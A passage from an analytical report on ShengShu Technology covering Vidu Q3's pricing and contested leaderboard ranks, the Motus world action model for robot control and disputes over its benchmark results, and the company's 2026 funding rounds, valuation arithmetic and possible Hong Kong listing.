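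For comparison, Cloudflare's *Vidu Q3 Pro* lists a price of 12.5 cents a second at 720p, or 62.5 cents for five seconds. At the assumed rent, the card time alone costs about that much with the unaccelerated 14-billion-parameter model and a third of a cent with the accelerated one. Q3 is a different model, and its price also has to cover training, idle machines and staff. Still, savings on this scale leave room for lower prices or higher margins. A full 16-second clip at 1080p costs $2.40 at Cloudflare's rate, so a customer who needs five attempts pays $12 for one usable shot.

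Q3's customers waited much longer than two seconds for a video. Magic Hour's *Text to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026) lists Q3 Pro at about 139 seconds per video in April 2026. The older Q2 took 39 seconds, according to figures cited in *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter.

### How viewers' votes become a rank

ShengShu's publicity for Q3 relies on Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its evaluators watch two clips made from the same prompt by different models, without knowing which model made which, and choose the one they prefer. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model then looks for the set of scores that best explains all the votes. On the usual Elo scale, borrowed from chess, a model that is d points ahead of another should win this share of their comparisons:

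P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins 64 per cent of the time, and one with a 20-point lead wins only 53 per cent. Viewers may therefore see little difference between models that are several places apart in a ranking.

The late-2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* requires evaluators to play each clip for at least eight seconds. About one in five text-to-video comparisons is a check with an agreed answer, and failing these checks cancels all the votes from that session. The rules may have been looser when Q3 came out. Artificial Analysis ranks models separately for text input, picture input and editing, each with and without sound. None of these rankings covers reference-to-video, the function ShengShu has worked on longest. For that function, the company cites first place in a ranking by SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark group.

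Q3's reported ranks range from first to sixteenth. The January figure below comes from ShengShu Technology, and the February one from Arena (2026), a separate voting site. On 6 April, Magic Hour, a video tool company, copied Artificial Analysis's scores to its text leaderboard and its *Image to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026). The last two figures come from copies of Artificial Analysis's *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* and *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*.

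| Date in 2026 | Category | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Not specified | 2nd in the world, 1st in China |
| 10 February | Picture input (Arena) | 7th, the highest Chinese entry |
| 6 April | Text input, apparently without sound | 9th |
| 6 April | Picture input, apparently without sound | 9th |
| June | Text input with sound | 10th |
| October | Picture input with sound | 16th |

The fall from second to ninth is mostly due to newer models. Of the eight models ahead of Q3 for text input on 6 April, six had come out in February or March. The other two, from xAI and the American company Runway, led it by five and three points respectively, close to a tie. *Alibaba leads $290m investment for Shengshu Vidu AI world model*, a CNBC report of 10 April, describes Q3 as "top ten", which is correct for that date.

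Q3's claim to first place is more doubtful than its claim to second. ShengShu said in its April press release, as carried by MarTech Series, that Q3 was "No.1 globally" at launch, but in January the company had claimed only second place, when it had every reason to advertise a first. Grok Imagine also topped both the text and picture rankings when xAI launched it at around the same time. PixVerse, a Chinese competitor, claimed second place for its own model in early 2026, but both companies' claims to second place can be true if they refer to different days.

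### Customers, and a revenue figure without a base

ShengShu sells subscriptions to people who use Vidu's website or app, and charges by the second of video to companies that connect their own software to the model through a programming interface (API). Some of these companies offer Vidu to their own users. ShengShu names as customers PhotoGrid, a photo-editing platform, Pollo AI, which offers AI video tools, and Odin, a fashion brand that uses Vidu to let shoppers try on clothes virtually.

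By January 2026 the company counted more than 40 million creators, more than 10,000 developers and business customers, and over 500 million generated videos. That is an average of about 12 videos per creator since the launch, so many of the 40 million probably tried Vidu a few times and left. Commercial projects made up over 70 per cent of the output. The release does not include the number of paying creators.

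ShengShu says that users and revenue both grew more than tenfold in 2025. The January and April releases don't include revenue in yuan or dollars. Tenfold growth is also easier from a small base, and Vidu had been open to the public for only five months when 2025 began. Investors were evidently satisfied, since they put another 600 million yuan into ShengShu about two months before the April round.

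### OpenAI gives up Sora

On 24 March 2026, seventeen days before ShengShu announced that round, OpenAI said it would close the Sora app and API. The standalone app was six months old. It had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January downloads had fallen by 45 per cent, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The closure also ended a deal in which Disney was to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, before any money had been paid.

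Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* reported that OpenAI's spokesperson gave growing demand for computing power as the reason for the shutdown and said the Sora research team would continue with world simulation for robotics. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) describes the move as part of an effort to simplify the company's products. Money was clearly a factor too. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on users' videos, or about $5.5 billion a year. Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026) adds that industry sources thought Sora had fallen behind its competitors.

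The votes only partly support those sources. On 6 April Sora 2 Pro was 19th for text input on Artificial Analysis, where Chinese companies held the first five places, but it was still fourth on Arena. The closure removed a famous brand and left developers who had built on Sora's API looking for a replacement. Vidu was not the obvious choice, since Q3 Pro cost $9.60 a minute, far less than Sora 2 Pro at $30 but more than the standard Sora 2 at $6. It also had competition. ByteDance had just added Seedance 2.0, one of the two top-ranked models, to its popular editing app CapCut, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, and Google and xAI were still selling their own video generators.

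## December 2025: Motus turns video prediction into robot control

ShengShu had already begun moving into robots when OpenAI closed Sora. On 16 December 2025, Zhu's group at Tsinghua released Motus, the first of ShengShu's world action models, with about 8 billion parameters. The paper by Bi and colleagues lists only Tsinghua, Peking University and the chip designer Horizon Robotics as affiliations, not ShengShu.

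### Scarce recordings, plentiful video

Robot recordings are scarce and expensive, and those made on one robot are of limited use on another, because robots differ in their number of joints and in what each number in a command means. Video is plentiful, but the data easiest to collect in bulk is usually the hardest to transfer to a robot, according to The Decoder's *World action models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*. The extreme case is first-person video of people's daily lives, which has no action labels (numerical records of the movements).

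The bet behind Motus is that a model trained to predict video already knows much of what a robot needs. The choice of a movement can be split into two parts. With o for the present frame, o′ for the frames that follow, a for the movements and ℓ for the instruction:

p(a ∣ o, ℓ) = Σ p(o′ ∣ o, ℓ) · p(a ∣ o, o′, ℓ)

The sum runs over all possible futures o′. The first factor is a video generator, which can learn from any video with a description. The second is an inverse dynamics model, which infers what movement led from one frame to the next. It needs robot recordings, but it solves a much narrower problem. If the gripper is three centimetres closer to the cup in the next frame, the arm can have moved it there in only a few ways, whatever the task. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula to describe many world action models.

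Motus jointly trains the two parts, which Zhu's group had built separately a few months earlier. *Vidar* (2025) describes a video diffusion model followed by an inverse dynamics model that learns to mask out part of each frame. When the group replaced the masked model with an ordinary image network, success in one of three test scenarios fell from 66.7 to 26.7 per cent. So a good video prediction is of little use if it is poorly converted into movements.

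### Three experts with shared attention

Motus joins three transformers, which Bi and colleagues call experts. The video expert is Alibaba's Wan 2.2, with 5 billion parameters. The understanding expert is a small network that processes the output of Qwen3-VL-2B, an Alibaba model that interprets pictures and text. The action expert, with 642 million parameters, is new. About 7.1 billion of Motus's 8 billion parameters, or nearly nine-tenths, started out in Wan and Qwen3-VL.

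Each expert has 30 blocks and processes its own tokens with its own weights, except during attention, when the tokens of all three experts form one sequence. A token for a wrist movement can then draw on the patch of predicted video that shows the cup's handle and on Qwen3-VL's representation of the instruction. Separate experts let Motus reuse existing models and keep what they had learned, which was hard in an earlier design, Unified World Models, because it sent everything through a single stack of blocks.

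Motus plans 1.6 seconds at a time, as 48 movements at 30 a second and eight video frames at five a second. Each frame takes many more tokens than a movement, so at equal rates, according to Bi and colleagues, the network would concentrate on predicting video and get worse at predicting movements.

The training loss adds the errors of two velocity estimates, one for movements and one for video:

L = E [ ‖vₐ − (εₐ − a)‖² + ‖vₒ − (εₒ − o′)‖² ]

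Here vₐ and vₒ are the network's estimates, and εₐ and εₒ are the random noise in the movements and the frames.

### Latent actions

Wan had learned from web video and Qwen3-VL from pictures and text, but the action expert had learned nothing. To train it on video without action labels, Bi and colleagues invented substitute labels. A latent action is a short list of numbers, inferred from the motion between two frames, that stands in for the unknown movement. It takes three steps to make one:

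1. A ready-made network compares two consecutive frames and calculates how far, and in which direction, each point moved. The result is called optical flow.
2. An autoencoder compresses the flow into four tokens of 512 numbers each.
3. A small additional network reduces those 2,048 numbers to 14.

A real robot command is about the same size, since controlling two six-joint arms, each with a gripper, also takes 14 numbers. If a person in a video lifts a cup, the 14 numbers summarise an upward motion at the cup's position in the picture.

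Nothing in these steps makes the numbers resemble robot commands. Bi and colleagues therefore mixed 90 per cent unlabelled data with 10 per cent for which they knew the real movements, and used this loss:

L = L_flow + λ‖a_real − a_pred‖² + βL_KL

L_flow measures the autoencoder's error in rebuilding the flow. The second term, which needs labelled data, pulls the latent action towards the real one. The third, weighted by a β of one millionth, keeps the codes in a regular range. Some of the labelled data comes from robot arms moving at random with no task, which is easy to collect because nobody has to steer them.

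One weakness is that optical flow records all motion. When someone wearing a camera turns their head, the whole picture moves even if their hands are still. The labelled tenth should push the encoder towards motion caused by arms, but it probably can't remove this problem completely.

### The data pyramid and the training stages

Bi and colleagues arrange their data in a six-level pyramid, with the most data at the bottom and the data closest to the robot's actual job at the top.

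| Level | Data | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The target robot doing its tasks | 2,000 |
| 5 | Other robots doing tasks | 751,153 |
| 4 | Random arm movements | 1,000 |
| 3 | Simulated robots | 27,500 |
| 2 | First-person video of people | 230,949 |
| 1 | Web data, already used to train Wan and Qwen3-VL | not counted |

Training has three stages. The first trains only the video expert, on data from levels 2, 3 and 5, and takes about 8,000 GPU-hours. The second trains all three experts on levels 2 to 5 with latent actions, while Qwen3-VL stays fixed, and takes 10,000 GPU-hours. The third uses real movements from the target robot and takes about 400 GPU-hours.

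Although video is plentiful, human video makes up less than a quarter of the recordings in levels 2 to 5, and 97 per cent of level 5 comes from a single robot model, AgiBot's Genie-1. Internet video contributes to Motus almost entirely through the earlier training of Wan and Qwen3-VL.

### One network, five uses

Motus applies UniDiffuser's separate noise levels to video and movements, so the user again picks a task by setting the two levels (T is the maximum):

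| Use | Noise in the video | Noise in the movements | With the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video generator | falls from T to 0 | stays at T | A clip of a robot picking up the cup |
| World model | falls from T to 0 | stays at 0 | What the camera will show after a given movement |
| Inverse dynamics model | stays at 0 | falls from T to 0 | Which movement produced these frames |
| Policy | stays at T | falls from T to 0 | Which movement to make |
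| Joint predictor | falls from T to 0 | falls from T to 0 | A movement and the frames it should produce |

Suppose a robot arm is told to "pick up the cup" and Motus runs as a joint predictor. The camera takes a picture, which Qwen3-VL processes together with the instruction. The program fills the eight future frames and 48 movements with random numbers. Then, ten times over, the network estimates the velocities and the program moves all the numbers part of the way towards a clean result. For example, if the elbow's angle at one moment should be 0.5 and its random starting value is −0.7, the velocity is the starting value minus the right one, −0.7 − 0.5 = −1.2. If the network's estimates are perfect, ten equal steps of 0.12 in the opposite direction bring the angle from −0.7 to 0.5. The program refines the frames at the same time, so the arm's movements and the predicted images of the gripper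 closing round the cup constrain each other throughout.

The robot then carries out the movements, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats. If the cup has slipped, the new picture shows it lying on the table, and the next plan starts from that position.

The evidence for the separate modes is uneven. As a world model, Motus produced video close to real robot recordings, but Bi and colleagues didn't compare it with any other model. As an inverse dynamics model, it had an average squared error of 0.014, against 0.044 and 0.122 for two small networks. But according to the paper, those networks received only the current frame, while an inverse dynamics model also receives the frames that follow, which makes the task much easier.

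### RoboTwin 2.0 and the disputed lead

The main test of Motus was a simulator with 50 tasks for two-armed robots, such as handing over a block or hanging up a mug. In *RoboTwin 2.0*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) generate the simulator's demonstrations automatically. A language model writes a program for the task, the simulator runs it ten times, and a second model identifies the step that failed. The first model then corrects the program, for up to five rounds. Robots can be tested in clean scenes or in randomised ones with clutter and varying backgrounds, lighting and table heights. In four tasks on real robots, adding 1,000 simulated demonstrations to ten real ones raised the success rate by an average of 24.4 percentage points.

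In the original benchmark, models trained only in clean scenes, with 50 demonstrations per task. The success rate of one model, π₀, fell from 46.4 per cent in clean scenes to 16.3 per cent in randomised ones. Bi and colleagues added 500 randomised demonstrations per task and trained on all tasks together. This makes their randomised test easier, because the models have already trained on that kind of variation. Bi and colleagues ran 100 trials of each task in each condition.

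Bi and colleagues compared Motus with two VLAs, X-VLA and π₀.₅. The latter, like its predecessor π₀, comes from the American company Physical Intelligence, which is unrelated to the Shanghai team of the same name. They reported that Motus led π₀.₅ by 45 points, but most of that lead disappeared when Li, Zhang and colleagues reran π₀.₅ with its original software for *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to numerical differences in the converted version that the Motus team had used.

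| Model | Clean scenes, % | Randomised scenes, % |
|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅, run by Bi and colleagues | 42.98 | 43.84 |
| π₀.₅, run by Li and colleagues | 82.7 | 76.8 |
| X-VLA | 72.80 | 72.84 |
| Motus without stages 1 and 2 | 77.56 | 77.00 |
| Motus without stage 2 | 82.26 | 81.86 |
| Motus | 88.66 | 87.02 |

On the corrected figures, Motus leads π₀.₅ by about 6 points in clean scenes and 10 in randomised ones. With 5,000 trials per condition, that is still a real advantage, but a much more modest one. LingBot-VA, which Li and colleagues built on the same Wan network, scored higher than Motus, at 92.0 and 91.1 per cent.

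### What the ablations isolate

In an ablation test, which removes parts of a system to measure what they contribute, stage 1 added about 5 points to the average success rate in randomised scenes and stage 2 added another 5. Results on individual tasks varied much more. Success at picking up two bottles in clean scenes was 58 per cent without either stage, 7 per cent after stage 1 alone and 96 per cent after both. Stage 2 evidently fixed a problem with that task, but the test can't separate the effect of latent actions from that of the extra training.

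These figures do not measure the value of internet video. The version without stages 1 and 2 still starts from Wan's weights, which were already trained on web video, and Yuan and colleagues list it as "Motus from WAN2.2". Stages 1 and 2 also used 27,500 simulated recordings from RoboTwin, the same number as the final training on the benchmark. If they are the same recordings, part of the gain comes from more practice on the benchmark's own tasks. A direct test would replace Wan with the same network without the web video training, and Bi and colleagues did not run one.

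Yuan and colleagues came closer with Fast-WAM, which also builds on Wan 2.2. It averaged 91.8 per cent on RoboTwin when its robot training included video prediction, and 83.8 per cent when it didn't, so learning to predict video seems to help a network choose movements. Fast-WAM also beat Motus without any large-scale robot training before the benchmark, which shows that a high score doesn't require the 18,000 GPU-hours of stages 1 and 2.

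### Real robots

Bi and colleagues tested Motus on two real two-armed robots, using 100 demonstrations of each task for training. Many tasks have several steps, so they gave partial credit. In the coffee task on the AC-One robot, for example, an attempt that ended after closing the machine's lid earned 0.8 points. Motus scored 62 per cent on this task but completed it in only two of ten attempts. The table therefore also lists the number of complete successes, counted from the paper's detailed results.

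| Robot | Measure | π₀.₅ | Motus without pretraining | Motus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-One | Average partial score, % | 14.8 | 25.9 | 63.2 |
| AC-One | Complete successes | 15 of 136 | 36 of 136 | 71 of 136 |
| Agilex-Aloha-2 | Average partial score, % | 48.6 | 26.6 | 59.3 |
| Agilex-Aloha-2 | Complete successes | 44 of 116 | 21 of 116 | 47 of 116 |

Motus leads π₀.₅ by a wide margin on AC-One, though the π₀.₅ scores may be too low if the team used the same converted software as in the simulator. On Agilex-Aloha-2, the two models completed almost the same number of attempts. The published average for that robot leaves out two tests with a cube. In one, the cube lay outside the area used in training, and π₀.₅ put it on the plate in 11 of 16 attempts, while Motus did so in five. Including both tests reduces Motus's lead in partial score from about 11 points to 4. Motus never completely folded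 a towel in 40 attempts. Bi and colleagues write that Motus was better on all tasks on both robots, but their tables contradict this.

Motus completed about twice as many attempts on each robot as the version without pretraining, which suggests that stages 1 and 2 also help outside the simulator.

### The case for skipping the video

According to *VLALagBench* (2026), a VLA usually joins a vision-language model to an action expert that outputs a short sequence of movements. A world action model starts from a video generator instead. It learns from future frames as well as movements, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains.

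A VLA saves the time needed to generate those frames. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* that the world action models they tested took at least 4.8 times as long per step as π₀.₅. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) adds a compact, image-free forecast to π₀.₅. It roughly matched Motus on LIBERO, a simulator benchmark with single-arm tasks, with about one-nineteenth of the delay. Delay matters because the arm acts on an old picture. LingBot-VA needs about half a second to plan one set of movements, and in that time a cup sliding at 20 centimetres a second moves 10 centimetres.

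World action models have an advantage when conditions change. Zhang and colleagues at Huawei found them robust to changes in lighting, layout and image noise. π₀.₅ could match them on some tasks, but it needed a much wider range of robot data. Zhang's team classes Motus as a hybrid because it relies on a separate vision-language model, and found that hybrids had intermediate robustness. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports that world action models also often made better progress towards the right object and disturbed other objects less, though its evidence doesn't establish that predicting the future is the cause.

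Motus can run with or without predicting future frames, so its two modes show how much prediction helps. In randomised scenes, it scored 87.02 per cent as a joint predictor of frames and actions and 83.90 per cent as a policy, which outputs only actions. Predicting frames therefore added about 3 points, and Motus beat the corrected π₀.₅ score even without it. The case for policy mode is weaker on speed, because the published procedure keeps the noisy frames in the network's input at all ten steps, so much of the computation remains.

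Researchers disagree about whether robots need to generate video of the future while they work. Fast-WAM predicts video only during training. It scored 91.8 per cent on RoboTwin, against 90.6 and 91.3 per cent for two versions that also generated frames during operation, and it needs only 190 milliseconds per plan. But in *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of model on a large and varied collection of real recordings and then tested it on unfamiliar tasks. In simulation it succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time, against 96.7 per cent for a version that generated the future first. On real robots the figures were 13.3 and 80.0 per cent. On familiar LIBERO tasks the two versions differed by about a percentage point.

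That pattern would explain why the gap in Motus is so small, since its RoboTwin test resembles its training. It would also mean that RoboTwin doesn't measure most of the benefit of video prediction. A result from LingBot-VA fits the pattern less well, because the model's success on RoboTwin fell from 92.93 to 48.31 per cent when Li and colleagues removed video prediction. They had designed its action part to work from predicted frames, so removing the frames may do more damage than it would in a model designed to work without them.

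The speed gap has narrowed. Kapoor and colleagues found that running the video network once, without producing a finished picture, kept most of the benefit with about a sixth of the delay. *RealtimeWAM* (2026) reports a delay of 12.2 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, and an accuracy loss of less than 1 per cent.

### What the group released, and the limits

The group published the training code and three sets of weights: the video expert after stage 1, the whole model after stage 2, and a version trained for RoboTwin. Anyone with the hardware can therefore adapt Motus to another robot. According to the code page of Bi and colleagues, running the model takes more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, or about 41 with the text encoder running too, and training takes more than 80. *Faster-WAM* (2026) could not fit the complete model on a 24-gigabyte card and had to time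 its parts separately. Bi and colleagues presented the paper at CVPR in 2026.

The paper's closing section, "Conclusion and Limitations", lists only plans: better architectures, more general knowledge of motion, and latent actions learned from general internet video. Motus had not yet taken that last step, which would let it make full use of plentiful video. It also struggled with unfamiliar objects. Its average on three tasks from VLABench, another simulator benchmark, fell from 48 per cent with familiar kinds of object to 25 per cent with new ones, only slightly ahead of π₀.₅ at 43 and 22.

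Li and colleagues add that Motus has no lasting memory. It plans each 1.6-second stretch from the current frame, so a robot told to wipe a plate six times cannot keep count of its wipes.

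## The April 2026 round, the next round and the listing plan

ShengShu announced its Series B round on Friday, 10 April 2026, less than four months after Motus became public. The company gave the amount as 2 billion yuan in its English notice and "nearly" 2 billion in its Chinese notice. Mo and Kim converted 2 billion yuan to $292.59 million, at 6.8355 yuan to the dollar, but the amount is not known that precisely. If "nearly" meant 1.9 billion yuan, ShengShu received about $278 million.

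ShengShu described the purpose of the money in broad terms. Zhu wants a single architecture to cover every stage from perception to action, according to Dou, so that the model understands a scene, generates what comes next and interacts with the real world in a closed loop. The company argues that language models have a limited grasp of physical laws because they learn mainly from text, according to techsoda1, in *阿里雲領投生數科技B輪融資,搶進通用世界模型與實體AI應用*. The general world model is supposed to take in sight, sound and touch, with uses ranging from games and video to self-driving cars and humanoid robots. This plan goes far beyond the published Motus, which works with pictures, text and movements. Touch would be a particular problem for ShengShu, which relies on video, because video doesn't record touch.

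Dou says ShengShu was already working with several leading robotics companies on machines for factories, commercial services and homes, but doesn't name the companies. ShengShu gave no timetable for the general world model. Neither Dou nor Mo and Kim report how ShengShu would divide the money between Vidu and robots, or between computing power, data and staff.

The three training stages of Motus took about 18,400 GPU-hours, which would cost about $55,000 at an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour. The April round would pay for the same training more than 5,000 times. This rough estimate excludes failed experiments, salaries, robot data collection and the much larger cost of training Wan and Qwen3-VL, which Alibaba had already paid. Still, ShengShu clearly didn't need 2 billion yuan to make another model of that size. The amount makes sense if the company intends to train far larger models or to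 pay for a base model of its own.

### Eight investors, two sets of names

Mo and Kim name Alibaba Cloud and seven other investors. Chinese reports name the same group, but some of the Chinese names are not translations of the English ones, so it is easy to count an investor twice when combining the lists. The table matches the English and Chinese names. 刘 lists the investors in the same order as Mo and Kim, which supports the less obvious pairs.

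| English name | Chinese name | Position before the round |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud (lead) | 阿里云 | Not listed as a shareholder |
| Andon Haitang | 九安海棠 | New |
| China Internet Investment Fund | 中网投 | New |
| TAL Education Group | 好未来 | New |
| Luminous Ventures | 光合创投 | New |
| LINK-X Capital | 星连资本 | Existing shareholder |
| Delta Capital | 达泰资本 | Existing shareholder |
| Baidu Ventures | 百度风投 | Existing shareholder |

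Chinese sources differ on the name of Andon's investment vehicle. 刘 calls it 九安创投 ("Andon Ventures"), while 信報財經新聞's *新股IPO丨AI視頻平台生數科技據悉考慮來港上市 阿里持股* (2026) uses 九安海棠, which corresponds to the English name.

The China Internet Investment Fund, which Dou describes as a national strategic investment fund, is the state investor in the group. The reports don't give its stake or mention any special rights, so its presence is evidence of official approval but not of control. ShengShu had also received public money from the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund before April.

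Ant Group, which led ShengShu's first round, is missing from the April lists. So is Qiming Venture Partners, which had invested again only two months earlier. Either may have kept all its shares and bought no new ones.

### What the company was worth

ShengShu declined to disclose its valuation, techsoda1 reported. Chinese press reports put it at 12 billion yuan, up from 8 billion in February, while 钟 gives a post-money valuation of more than $2 billion. The two April figures look inconsistent at first, since 12 billion yuan was only about $1.76 billion at the exchange rate Mo and Kim used.

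They agree if the 12 billion is the value before the new money arrived:

12 billion + 2 billion = 14 billion yuan

14 billion / 6.8355 ≈ $2.05 billion

This reconciliation is an inference from the arithmetic, and neither ShengShu nor its investors have confirmed it. It still holds if the round was only "nearly" 2 billion yuan. A post-money valuation of $2 billion is 13.67 billion yuan, and any round of more than 1.67 billion yuan would bring the valuation above that.

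The same choice determines how much of the company the eight investors bought together:

| | If 12 billion yuan is pre-money | If 12 billion yuan is post-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the round | 12 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Value after the round | 14 billion yuan ($2.05 billion) | 12 billion yuan ($1.76 billion) |
| Stake sold | 2 / 14 = 14.3% | 2 / 12 = 16.7% |
| Agrees with "more than $2 billion" | Yes | No |

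The yuan had risen to about 6.74 to the dollar in 钟's August conversions, but even at that rate 12 billion yuan is only $1.78 billion. This makes 14.3 per cent the better estimate, unless one of the two reported valuations is wrong.

Alibaba Cloud's share of that 14.3 per cent is unknown. If it put in half the money, it bought 7.1 per cent of ShengShu. If the eight named investors were the only ones and Alibaba Cloud put in more than any of the others, as a lead investor usually does, it bought more than an eighth of the shares on offer, or about 1.8 per cent of the company. Its stake could therefore be anywhere between 1.8 and 14.3 per cent. Even 14.3 per cent is far from a controlling stake, although contracts between investors can give a small shareholder a board seat or a veto over certain decisions.

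The February figure of 8 billion yuan has the same ambiguity. If it was the value after the February round, the share price rose by half in two months, as the company's value went from 8 billion to 12 billion yuan. If it was the value before that round, the company was worth 8.6 billion yuan afterwards, and the share price rose by about 40 per cent.

OpenAI's decision to close Sora and ShengShu's reported revenue growth may have contributed to the increase. Vidu Q3's position in the public rankings can hardly explain it, because newer models overtook it during those same weeks. ShengShu had also changed how it presented itself. In February it raised money as a developer of video models, which Zhu said could "evolve into" world models, according to Chowdhry's *ShengShu Technology: Multimodal Video Model Developer Raises RMB 600M+ Series A+*. By April the stated purpose of the round was to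 develop a general world model. Investors may have paid more for a share in a future robotics business than for one in a video service with many competitors, but they have not published their reasoning.

This kind of valuation is also less reliable than the market value of a listed company, because it applies the price of the newest shares to every share. New investors in a start-up often receive rights that older shareholders lack, such as getting their money back first if the company is sold at a low price. When they do, their shares are worth more than the others, so the headline valuation is too high. ShengShu has not published the terms of its shares.

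### Eight rounds in three years

ShengShu had completed eight funding rounds by August 2026, according to 钟. Three were in 2026 and the other five were in the company's first three years. Ant Group led the first, in June 2023. Chowdhry, reporting on the February 2026 round, separates existing backers from new ones and so identifies some of the investors who joined after the first round.

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead | Other named investors | Reported valuation |
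|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | First round | Not established | Ant Group | Not established | Not established |
| Between June 2023 and February 2026 | Four rounds, by subtraction | Not established | Not established | Among the backers by February 2026: Qiming Venture Partners, Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, G&O, C&D Emerging Industry Equity Investment, Guowen Hechuang | Not established |
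| February 2026 | A+ | More than 600 million yuan | Zhongguancun Science City and LINK-X Capital | Wondershare, Visual China Group, TRS and the five backers above | 8 billion yuan |
| April 2026 | B | Nearly 2 billion yuan | Alibaba Cloud | The seven others matched above | 12 billion yuan, probably pre-money; more than $2 billion post-money |
| July 2026 | B+ | $500 million (about 3.4 billion yuan) | Not named | Not named | Not given |

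The plus sign marks a round that a company raises between two lettered ones, often because it needs money, or can get it on good terms, before it is ready for the next lettered round. A plus round can be larger than the round before it, and ShengShu's B+ round was about 1.7 times the size of its B round.

Accounts of the February round differ on who led it. 钟 names only LINK-X, while Chowdhry says LINK-X led it with Zhongguancun Science City, an investment company from Beijing's main technology district. techsoda1 mentions neither and attributes the money to Qiming and others. Chowdhry's list of investors is the fullest and is compatible with the other two accounts, since it includes Qiming as an existing backer that increased its investment.

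The new strategic investors in February were companies close to Vidu's market. Wondershare makes video editing software, Visual China Group licenses photographs and footage, and TRS sells software for analysing text and data. All three could plausibly use a video generator or sell one to their own customers. The April announcement instead listed a cloud company, a state fund and an education company, which fits the move from a video product towards a more general and more expensive technology.

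### The July round

On 6 July 2026, less than three months after the April announcement, ShengShu said it had raised another $500 million. 刘 calls this the largest single round so far in China's general world model field. That ranking depends heavily on how the field is defined, because ShengShu uses the term "general world model" for its own plan. The round was not the largest among Chinese video generators. Kling AI, Kuaishou's video business, had raised $2.8 billion by August from investors including Alibaba and Tencent, according to 钟.

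Neither 刘 nor 钟 names an investor in the July round or gives a valuation for it. 钟's figure of more than $2 billion belongs to April, and repeating it in August makes it look more current than it is. A limit on the stake sold is nevertheless easy to calculate. Suppose the July investors paid the same price per share as the April investors. The company was then worth $2.05 billion before their money arrived and $2.55 billion afterwards, and they bought

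0.5 / 2.55 ≈ 19.6%

The investors would have received a smaller stake at a higher price, for example 10.9 per cent at twice the April price. Investors seldom put in this much money at a lower price than in the previous round unless the company is in trouble, so 19.6 per cent is probably close to the upper limit.

The combined effect on an early shareholder is considerable. Take someone who held 10 per cent before the February round and bought nothing in 2026. If the 8 billion yuan was a post-money valuation, the February round reduced the holding to 9.25 per cent. The April round took it to 7.9 per cent, and a July round at the April price would take it to 6.4 per cent. The shares would still have risen in value from 740 million yuan to about 1.1 billion, because their price had gone up by half. (The example ignores any new shares that ShengShu issued to its staff.)

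The three rounds of 2026 brought in nearly 6 billion yuan (about $880 million) by 钟's count, more than half of it in July. Zhu said such sums were needed because the field had entered a phase in which scale would drive jumps in ability. According to 刘, Zhu also called a large and varied body of data centred on video the most feasible route to a general world model, and described this as an emerging consensus in the industry. Learning from video helped robots in both Fast-WAM and iWAM, which fits a weaker version of that claim, but neither result shows that spending ten times as much would bring a comparable gain.

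### Towards a listing in Hong Kong

ShengShu had begun preparing for the stock market before it announced the April round. On 30 March 2026 it became a joint-stock company and added 股份 ("joint-stock") to its registered name, which went from 北京生数科技有限公司 to 北京生数科技股份有限公司, according to 钟. In China an ordinary limited company can have no more than 50 shareholders, who hold percentages of its capital. A joint-stock company divides its capital into equal shares, which it can sell to the public once regulators and an exchange allow it. The change doesn't commit a company to listing. It came eleven days before the funding announcement, so the April investors very likely knew that ShengShu was considering a listing.

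The listing plan became public on 18 August. ShengShu was considering an initial public offering (IPO) in Hong Kong, possibly in 2027, and hoped to raise more than $500 million. It was working with the Chinese investment banks China International Capital Corporation (CICC) and CITIC Securities. These details come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, according to 信報財經新聞. ShengShu and both banks declined to comment. 钟 adds that the talks were continuing and that the size and timing could change.

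An IPO of that size would match the July round. If ShengShu sold $500 million of new shares at a valuation of $2.55 billion before the sale, the lowest likely figure after July, the public would own about 16 per cent of the company. A higher valuation would again mean a smaller percentage. A listing appeals to the venture investors mainly because it would eventually let them sell their shares, which have few buyers while the company is private.

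The timing looked favourable. Companies had raised about $40 billion through Hong Kong IPOs in 2026 by the middle of August, according to 中财网's *阿里巴巴支持AI视频平台生数科技拟香港IPO* (2026), and the year was on course to be the best in some time. ShengShu's offering would be little more than 1 per cent of that amount. However, 钟 reports that one competitor, PixVerse, was planning to list in Hong Kong as early as 2026 and that another, Kling AI, was expected to do so eventually. Investors will then be able to compare the companies' accounts directly, and whichever lists first will influence the price the others can ask.

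An IPO would be most useful to outsiders for its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. The prospectus would contain audited accounts, including the revenue behind ShengShu's claim of tenfold growth. It would also list the main shareholders, including Alibaba Cloud if its stake is large enough, and describe the earlier funding rounds. There was no sign of a public filing by early December 2026. That doesn't rule out an application, because Hong Kong has allowed some technology companies to apply confidentially since 2025.

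## Why Alibaba Cloud invested

Alibaba does not appear to have publicly explained the investment. ShengShu announced the round, and CNBC's same-day report, *Alibaba leads $290m investment for Shengshu Vidu AI world model*, quotes ShengShu and Zhu but nobody from Alibaba. Its remark that Alibaba wanted "to jump on the trend" is the reporter's interpretation.

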